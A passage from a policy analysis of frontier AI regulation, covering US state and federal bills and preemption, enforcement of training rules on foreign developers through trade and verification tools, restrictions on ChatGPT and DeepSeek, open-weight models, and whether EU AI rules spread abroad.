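| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better ones | A prohibition until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties |
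| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems in operation | A working shutdown mechanism, which Homeland Security could order a company to use after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Senate negotiators' draft (no published text) | Design and release | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe releases |

The superintelligence bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 comes closest to a technology-forcing mandate. But its pause would end when the government had created an agency, so developers could not end it by inventing anything. The Senate draft's duty of care would begin with a model's design, but the draft would leave the internal-use gap largely open if its blocking power applied only to release.

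California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have a kill switch that could shut a model down completely before they began training it. According to CSIS, the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all leave that requirement out.

### What the Constitution allows states to do

States have written the only binding American rules on frontier AI, but they face a constitutional limit that Congress does not. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law. A developer could therefore argue that New York cannot regulate a training run in Indiana.

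The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California's voters had banned the sale of pork in the state if the breeding pigs had been kept in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so most of the farmers affected were in other states. The ban was a process rule enforced at the point of sale, since inspecting the meat can't show how the pigs were kept. All nine justices declined to strike the law down merely because it affected conduct elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that companies that choose to sell in several states must normally comply with the laws of each.

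This objection therefore does not prevent a state from requiring developers to train models in a certain way as a condition of selling them there. Checking that they had done so is a separate and harder problem.

The producers also argued that the burden on interstate commerce outweighed the benefit to California, and they lost on this point only 5 to 4. Six justices accepted that courts can still weigh such burdens, and four thought the producers had a strong enough case to continue. An AI developer might do better with this argument. A farmer can, at some expense, raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but a developer whose training methods California dictated might have to sell the resulting model in all fifty states or pay for a second training run.

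A state has the least power over a model that nobody in the state can buy. In the pork case, the Court distinguished an older decision against an Illinois law that had directly regulated transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. A state duty on internal use would invite the same challenge if it applied to a company that was based elsewhere and sold nothing in the state. California can avoid this problem, and Illinois cannot, because the companies to be regulated have their headquarters in California.

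### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override (preempt) state law by statute, but a president cannot do so alone. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it withheld part of the federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

The campaign has had some success without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a lighter one before any judge had decided the suits against it by xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*,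 2026). But Illinois passed its frontier law after the order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a trade group's request for a veto. This kind of pressure seems to work best on states that were already hesitating.

The administration has also tried to preempt state law through the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026 the agency sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

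Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a narrower proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

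The draft defined development as a developer's acts before deployment. States could still have made something close to product rules, but not process rules, and they might also have lost the power to regulate internal use. If a developer never deploys a model, everything it does with the model happens "prior to its deployment", so a state rule on internal use would arguably have been a rule on development. The draft's own audit and transparency duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

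The sponsors later split up the draft. Eleven bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the separate FRONTIER Act, which was then still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's and has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A state licence to train would probably be preempted too, because the clause covers any requirement to obtain outside approval for developing a model. A flat state limit on the size of training runs fits the three categories less clearly and might survive.

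### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and need to start again. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a combined bill that could get a floor vote in December.

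Trahan has already begun to rewrite the July text, which would have barred stricter state laws in the areas it covered. On 19 November her office published a summary of a version with what it calls floor preemption, which would let state laws more protective than the federal one survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would give states more freedom than the Clean Air Act gives California, because none of them would need a waiver.

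Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. That would bring federal law closer to covering the in-house work that sales rules do not cover. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She would then need votes from elsewhere. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and Democrats have 56. President Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats are about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. An AI law in 2027 therefore needs either substantial Republican support or the president's signature, and Republicans have generally wanted preemption in return for safety rules. A floor gives the industry much less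 of what it was bargaining for.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes this disagreement at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wanted one national standard and warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. He was thinking mainly of smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the failed Utah bill, said he would reintroduce it in 2027. He was content to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

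## Applying sales rules to models trained abroad

The EU and New York apply their rules to developers that trained their models on another continent. Finding out what a developer did there is harder, because most of the evidence is in a foreign data centre and in the company's own files. Governments already have this problem with imported drugs, steel and cotton, and they deal with it by requiring whoever wants to sell the goods to provide the evidence.

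### How governments police foreign factories

American drug law comes closest to a training mandate. Under it, a drug is "adulterated" if the maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the pills are chemically perfect. Before selling a new drug, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must prove through clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective, and describe where and how it will make the drug. Foreign plants must register with the FDA and name an agent in the United States.

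The FDA also sends inspectors abroad. They have no right to enter a factory in Hyderabad, but since 2012 the law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection. At the border, the FDA can turn away a shipment that merely appears to break the rules.

The system has sometimes failed badly. In 2007 and 2008 American patients received contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from a Chinese plant. The FDA had confused the plant with another of a similar name and had not inspected it. The standard purity tests of the time did not detect the contaminant, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. The Indian drug maker Ranbaxy gave the FDA false test data for years. A former employee exposed this, and in 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million.

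The EU's carbon border charge covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods. Importers will start paying in 2027 for goods imported since January 2026. Two identical steel bars can have very different emissions depending on the furnace, so the importer has to declare the emissions, and an accredited verifier has to confirm any figure that comes from the foreign plant. An importer without verified figures pays according to a default value, which the EU marks up so that firms do not gain by withholding figures.

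The United States puts the heaviest burden on importers of goods from Xinjiang, in western China. Since June 2022 the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has presumed that anything made there, even in part, was made with forced labour, and customs officers keep it out. An importer can rebut the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than American civil courts normally use. Importers usually try to show instead that their goods have no link to Xinjiang, using purchase orders, shipping papers and production records going back to the raw material. Laboratory tests can help, because isotopes in cotton fibre indicate where it grew, but they can't show whether the people who picked it were forced to.

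A foreign government may forbid its companies to cooperate. For years China kept American inspectors from examining the Chinese firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from the exchanges if inspections remained blocked, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. A regulator asking a Chinese developer for training records could be refused too, since China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. The audit case is encouraging, but the listed companies were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and few AI developers have that much at stake in one foreign market.

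### What trade law allows

The leading World Trade Organization (WTO) case on rules about how goods are produced is *US – Shrimp*. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to carry a device that lets sea turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, accepted that a country may in principle make access to its market depend on how other countries produce the goods.

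The United States lost anyway, because of how it applied the ban. It had required exporting countries to adopt a programme essentially the same as its own, negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used the turtle device. It then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

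The shrimp ban is an imperfect precedent for AI. It relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, whereas a country defending an AI rule would probably have to show that the rule was necessary to protect life or health, meaning that no milder measure would do. Access to a model over the internet is also probably a service, and WTO duties on services depend on which sectors a country has opened. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) conclude in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that trade controls on AI are lawful on their face if they are neither arbitrary nor disguised protectionism. But they say only that the exceptions "arguably" extend to production methods, and that it is debatable whether existing trade law covers AI at all.

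A hostile ruling would also be hard to enforce. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear a case since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing. The shrimp case is still a useful guide to drafting, because it suggests that a training mandate is easier to defend if it binds domestic developers equally, accepts foreign safety regimes that are just as effective, and gives each foreign developer a chance to prove its own compliance.

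### Evidence from a foreign training run

Most of the duties in a training mandate leave no trace in the finished weights, so a regulator would need other evidence.

| Duty | Evidence a regulator could demand | What the finished model would show |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training | An assessment filed before the run begins | Nothing |
| Test checkpoints during training | The saved checkpoints and dated test results | Nothing about the earlier checkpoints |
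| Stay below a compute limit | Data centre logs and rental invoices | A rough estimate at best |
| Leave out dangerous data | A list of the data, with digital fingerprints of the files | Sometimes a clue, if the model can recite the excluded text |
| Protect the weights from theft | Access logs and a security audit | Nothing |
| Report accidents during development | Incident records and interviews with staff | Nothing |

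Filing training plans before the run matters most, because it is the hardest step to fake later. Trager and colleagues propose that developers tell their regulator in advance how they will train the model, what data they will use and which hardware they will run it on. They add that the regulator should be able to check that the project ran on that hardware, and cite a method for this by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit.

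Such checks rely on the fact that training can be repeated. A developer saves checkpoints at intervals and records the data it used between them. An inspector picks one interval at random, repeats that part of the training and sees whether it ends with nearly the same weights. If a run cost $500 million, repeating 1 percent of it would cost about $5 million. A match is good evidence that the developer trained the model as it claimed, but it does not rule out a second, riskier model trained elsewhere or show that anyone acted on the test results.

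Data centres could supply evidence that the developer does not control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sort checks that governments could introduce in about a year by whether they verify where chips are, who is using them, or what they are being used for. Their paper is about enforcing American export controls, but they note that the same checks could help monitor international agreements. The third kind matters most for a training mandate, and it is the only one that requires inspecting the customer's work.

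A local representative gives the regulator someone to question and serve with legal papers. EU data protection law already requires one from many foreign companies, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforced that duty against Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. The company had no office in the EU, but the Garante decided that EU law applied because the service was accessible from Italy and available in Italian, according to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*. It also objected that the company's description of its training could lead Italian users to believe it was already using their conversations to refine its models, when it was not. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports a fine of €158,000 and lists the late appointment of an EU representative among the failings.

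So a European regulator can question an American developer about its training and penalise it based on the answer. But the Garante took 20 months to do so, from November 2024 to July 2026, and the fine was tiny. Officials could also find the violation by reading a public privacy notice.

How much these tools achieve would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator had to prove that a developer in another country skipped its checkpoint tests, it would usually lose. Under a presumption like the one for goods from Xinjiang, a developer that produced no records could not sell its model. A milder version would borrow the idea of default values from the carbon charge and put any undocumented model in the strictest risk class. Either rule would fall hardest on small developers with poor records, including some that had trained their models carefully.

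### Certifying countries instead of companies

If every importing country inspected every foreign developer, dozens of regulators would ask for the same trade secrets. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries instead. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and judge whether each country's laws met them and whether its officials enforced them. National regulators would still inspect developers, and a small country could ask the organization to monitor its developers.

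In one example, a certified country would license frontier models, the firms that train them and the larger data centres. The threshold for models is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips could not rent those chips to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers that were training frontier models. A developer would gain nothing by moving its training from one certified country to another.

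Members would enforce the scheme by refusing to import AI products from uncertified countries, or other goods whose makers had used such AI. They could also withhold specialised chips and other inputs from those countries, an idea that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) develops into a separate treaty.

In the stronger version of the plan, a country must adopt these trade bans to be certified itself. Governments are usually tempted to leave punishing rule-breakers to others, because trade bans reduce their own trade, but under this version a government that did so would lose its certificate.

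The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well governments apply them, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's government falls short. Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is good evidence that governments change their laws under this kind of pressure, but weaker evidence that the laws work, and Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

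The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its plan, including the difficulty of stopping software at a border. The ban on goods made with uncertified AI looks even harder to enforce, since nothing in a finished car shows which model its engineers consulted. Because inspectors might leak valuable methods to rivals, the plan leaves inspection to each developer's own government. It also covers only civilian AI, so a state could still train any model it wanted for its army.

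The great powers are a larger obstacle. They all want to keep nuclear weapons from spreading and airliners from crashing, but they compete on AI. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power and, by one count that The National Law Review reports, all 50 of the top-ranked models. If both stayed out, members would have to refuse nearly every frontier model, so they would probably grant exemptions instead.

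If one large market left, it could also lead others to leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about shared export controls on chips, which it describes as difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement.

Certification also needs a common standard, and governments are not close to one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions address the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI in their rules, 15 use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself and add a numerical trigger. South Korea's rules could therefore cover a model that another country's rules miss, even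 if both countries are equally serious about regulating AI.

If certification applies to whole countries, a careful developer in an uncertified country is shut out, much as boats in the shrimp case were shut out even though they used the turtle device. Trager and colleagues mention monitoring individual firms as an option, but worry that it would make certification less attractive to governments. Under the WTO's reasoning, individual firms may need their own way to qualify.

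### Italy's order against ChatGPT

All these schemes assume that a government can keep a non-compliant model out. Italy tried to do this with ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. The Garante, its data protection authority, objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator stopped a service partly because of how its developer had trained it. OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, but they could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country.

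Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured what happened next by following more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half over the first two business days, then recovered.

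The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because only about 2.4 percent of these users make a release on a normal day. The study also found no significant change in broader measures of activity or among programmers with no listed organisation. The evidence on evasion is clearer. Compared with a weighted mix of other EU countries, Italy saw a significant rise in Google searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

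Later work found a smaller effect on programmers' output. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week, and reports that VPN searches returned to their old level once the ban ended. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so most of the evasion probably happened on private ones. This matters for a sales rule because people risk very little by breaking it at home, but could lose their jobs for doing so on a company laptop.

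OpenAI restored the service at the end of April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. So the threat of losing the market worked within a month, even though many people could bypass the block. The Garante had complained about training, but it did not make OpenAI retrain the model.

### The restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was a harder test, because it had less business to lose in the countries that objected to it. In January 2025 the Garante ordered the two companies behind its chatbot to stop processing Italians' data, after they had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

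Another Italian agency, the competition authority, later got more cooperation from DeepSeek. It was investigating whether the company did enough to warn users that its answers might be false, and in December 2025 it closed the case in return for binding commitments. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists them. Most concern warnings in Italian, but DeepSeek also promised to reduce errors by filtering its training data carefully and by further training on specialised questions and answers.

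That is a promise about training from a Chinese developer to an Italian sales regulator. DeepSeek gave up little by making it, because it had told the authority that it was already improving its data, and officials in Rome would have trouble checking whether it complied. Still, DeepSeek had previously denied being subject to European law, and it was now accepting conditions from an Italian agency.

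South Korea restricted DeepSeek through the app stores. In February 2025 DeepSeek's apps became unavailable in the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores while the company negotiated with the privacy regulator. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used DeepSeek on their phones in one week of January, according to TRT World's *DeepSeek faces global heat as South Korea pauses app download*. The measure did little beyond stopping new downloads, since existing users could keep using the app and anyone could still open the chatbot on a computer. The service became available again at the end of April, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a country-by-country list that also includes Germany's request that Apple and Google remove the app.

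Most other governments restricted only their own staff. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Taiwan and the Czech Republic barred their public bodies from using it. The United States followed with an order, published in October 2026, that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The order also covers tools that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use all of them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order names no other Chinese developer, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with a model from Alibaba without breaching this order.

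These governments were acting as employers and customers, which is much easier than policing a market. They cited privacy and security concerns, and none asked how DeepSeek had tested its models during training.

### Open weights

A sales rule is hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because it applies only to sellers. When a company in Milan downloads a model's weights for free and runs them on its own computers, the developer receives no payment and may not know that the company is using the model. P, as defined earlier, is then close to zero, so the threat of exclusion has almost no force. Blocking the developer's website does not affect copies already downloaded, which users can run without a VPN.

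A government would be trying to remove foreign models that are already widely used. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed a billion downloads, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, are based on Qwen.

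Models derived from other models make it harder to say what a model is and who made it. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION moved to a Qwen base too. A country that refused models whose original training was undocumented would have to decide whether to refuse these as well. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how an American ban would treat a Chinese model that a US start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Drafters could give a derivative the same status as its base model. But any further training changes the model file, so inspectors could not identify a derivative just by comparing its file with a list of forbidden ones, and a company could lie about where its model came from.

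The largest open models are easier to control than small ones because running them takes so much hardware. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at half a byte each, occupies about a terabyte of memory. Running it would normally require at least six top-end chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so most users depend on a cloud company to run it. A small model can run on a laptop, where regulators are unlikely to find it.

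A sales rule can still bind companies that have something to lose in the country:

- cloud companies that host the model and charge for access;
- banks, hospitals and other firms that need a licence and already keep records for inspectors;
- contractors that sell to the government;
- companies that build the model into a product they sell, and the app stores that carry it.

The US government has considered working through such companies. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes options including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, official security warnings, and liability for American companies that host their models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and co-author of the proposal to regulate whole companies, predicted that the government would create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He also warned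 that scaring off the big cloud companies would push start-ups to "sketchier providers". OpenAI would gain from such a policy, but his warning is sound, because the government would lose its best point of control over everyone else if large hosts withdrew.

Pressure of this kind mostly affects careful users. A bank will drop an undocumented model if its supervisor objects, but a criminal planning a cyberattack will keep his copy. If the mandate is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, restricting the bank does little directly to achieve that. It could still reduce developers' income from hosted versions and give them less reason to release such models, but many developers give weights away for other reasons, such as winning users and prestige.

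A developer's home country may have more control over future releases than the countries where people use them. In October 2026 China proposed export restrictions on the core technology of its most advanced AI models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they would apply to models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get easier licensing. While the draft is pending, companies must register covered exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal could therefore slow the release of new weights.

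## Whether one large market's AI rules spread to others

A country could police foreign developers much more easily if they already followed its rules, or another country's equally strict ones, wherever they worked. Supporters of the EU's AI Act hoped it would have this effect. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, its Council of ministers announced that the Act could set "a global standard" (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

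The hope that one large market's AI rules will spread comes from the Brussels effect, the European counterpart of the California effect in cars. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. A 2019 survey cited in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* found that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users two of the GDPR's main rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, although no American federal law required either.

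### Bradford's five conditions

Under Bradford's theory, companies will follow EU rules worldwide if five conditions hold. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists them as market size, regulatory capacity, strict standards, an inelastic target and non-divisibility. Frontier AI meets some of these much better than others.

**Market size.** The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the 2022 study estimated its share of the world AI market at 15 percent or more. Developers do not publish a current EU figure for AI alone. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, when ChatGPT as a whole had about 800 million weekly users worldwide. These figures imply a share of 15 percent, but only roughly, because they count different things. About 23 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue came from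 Europe, but that includes countries outside the EU and was almost entirely from advertising.

Earning about 15 percent of their revenue in the EU gives developers a good reason to stay in that market, but less reason to sell the EU version elsewhere, because they would then take on costs that no law requires for the other 85 percent of their sales. For a company with that revenue split, the Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover equals about a fifth of a year's EU sales.

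**Regulatory capacity.** The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. The European Commission has hired lawyers and technical specialists for its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. But the law firm Slaughter and May reported that the code of practice for these models missed its May 2025 deadline. The code appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

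A company that meets the strictest rule can usually ignore the others. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) counted the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk among the few areas where the EU was stricter than other jurisdictions. That is less clear now because, although the EU's compute threshold is still lower than California's, Illinois requires outside audits and China makes developers register public chatbots with a regulator before launch. A developer that complies with the EU's rules therefore doesn't automatically comply with those of Illinois or China.

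For a market's rules to spread, their target must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot easily escape them. Neither European users nor a developer that trains abroad can readily escape the EU's AI Act. Almada and Radu add that a developer has little room to contest being placed in the systemic-risk category, because a compute threshold or a Commission decision determines which models belong there. The developer can still keep the model in-house or limit it to chosen partners outside the EU. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that early access to Anthropic's Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

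**Non-divisibility** is the condition that making separate versions for the EU and everyone else is impractical or too expensive. It is the hardest condition to judge because some parts of an AI product are much easier to split than others.

### How far a developer can split a model by country

Almada and Radu think that general-purpose models are hard to split into separate versions for different markets. Few companies can afford to train one, so the smaller firms that build products on these models cannot make their own European version. Even a large developer might find that running two sets of models costs more than following European rules everywhere.

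The argument that one large market's AI rules spread to others is strongest for the main training run. After that run, developers add much of what users see, and they can vary it by country at far lower cost.

| Part of the product | What a separate EU version requires | Likely effect of a strict EU rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | A second run, possibly at close to full cost | Strong, if the developer complies and sells one model |
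| Later training | More training on a copy of the weights | Moderate |
| Filters and features | A software setting based on the user's location | Weak |
| Release date | A later launch in the EU | None, unless the developer waits everywhere |
| Published documents | Nothing, because anyone can read them | Strong |

Developers can identify European users by their internet addresses or app stores, and the 2022 study expected this to be cheap. In October 2024 OpenAI brought ChatGPT's new advanced voice mode to the EU after holding it back. Press reports had blamed the delay on the Act's ban on AI that infers emotions, but Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, pointed out that the ban covers only workplaces and schools. In December 2024 OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in much of the world, but not in the EU or the UK, according to Fortune (2025).

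In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Jowitt's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. Meta still planned to release a text-only Llama there. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that the UK would get the multimodal version despite having similar data protection law.

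Meta gives Llama's weights away, so it could not enforce the restriction by blocking European users from a website and wrote it into the licence instead. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied people living in the EU and companies based there the right to use the multimodal models, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them. The exclusion did not require Meta to train a second model. European law had changed who could use the model without changing the version released elsewhere.

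Companies have divided training data by country. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its AI on the public posts of its European users after Ireland's data protection regulator objected, but it kept using posts by Americans. It began using European posts about a year later. A rule on training can therefore protect Europeans' data without changing how a company treats anyone else's.

A training mandate that covered the whole run, such as a duty to test every checkpoint, would be harder to follow for the EU market alone. But the rule would spread this way only if the developer first decided that the EU market was worth keeping.

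### The predictions and what has happened since

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They expected companies to follow parts of it worldwide, especially the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices and software that manages workers. They were more cautious about general-purpose models, which the draft did not specifically regulate. They thought the law would likely influence how some of these models were built worldwide, depending on whether the final version covered them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required changes early in development.

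In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year, Alex Engler argued that the effect would be smaller and would depend on how a product was built. LinkedIn's job recommendations use one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would affect nearly everyone. A firm that builds separate hiring software for each client could follow the EU rules only for European clients. Factories save money by making every product on the same line, but code is more flexible, so software companies have less reason to standardise.

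Engler did not discuss frontier models separately. By his reasoning, a model's weights resemble LinkedIn because every country uses the same ones, while its filters and features resemble the hiring software.

Neither side's central prediction has been tested, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. For general-purpose models, events so far fit Engler's view better. The final Act covers these models but mainly requires documents, tests and reports, which a developer can provide without training a different model. Developers have therefore been under little pressure to change the models they sell elsewhere.

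Siegmann and Anderljung were right that some firms would launch late in the EU. They also suggested that the EU's platform laws might affect big technology companies' AI products more than the AI Act would. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features out of the EU until 2025 because of uncertainty about one of those laws, the Digital Markets Act, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

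Other governments have a mixed record of copying the EU's AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that US states, notably California, might borrow from the EU but that the federal government probably would not. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that American lawyers described as influenced by the EU's, but replaced it with a lighter one in 2026. Almada reports that Brazil's AI bill takes its framework from the Act, while South Korea's and Japan's laws focus more on promoting innovation. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, but it has largely developed its own approach.

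California's SB 53 shares some provisions with the EU code, including a published safety framework and incident reports. This does not show that California copied the EU, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before either government required one. CSIS describes the emerging consensus on frontier AI as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which fits this history better than a rule spreading from Brussels.

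Crum similarly argues that governments are likely to watch each other and copy selectively, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. Political scientists call this pattern experimentalist governance. The EU would then be one influence among several and would also borrow from others.

### The side effect

Almada and Radu worry that countries copying the EU's AI Act would also copy a weakness in it. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power over the single market and wrote it as a product safety law. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. That works for a faulty toy, but it can miss harm to privacy or equality that builds up from many small acts. Companies might also assume that meeting the EU standard is enough.

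The argument also applies to training. A country that copied the Act's duties on models would also copy its exclusion of research done before a model reaches the market, and so would copy much of the internal-use gap.

Almada and Radu feared that the EU would also reshape a treaty on AI and human rights then under negotiation at the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members. The final treaty, opened for signature in September 2024, sets broad principles and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. Its weakness on companies did not come from copying the Act. The side effect they described depends on the Act spreading, which has not yet happened widely enough to test their theory.

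### How often developers have held models back from Europe

Until 2026, much of this debate relied on a few well-known cases. That year the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a systematic count covering 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

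Developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 percent in the UK (about 26). The other 89 percent reached the EU at the same time as the US. The two counts add up to about 67, close to the 68 cases that GovAI examined for causes, so a model held back from both places probably counts twice.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases, or 82 percent, mainly to regulation. Nine others appeared to have a different cause, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for European languages or a product that was not ready. The remaining three fell into neither group.

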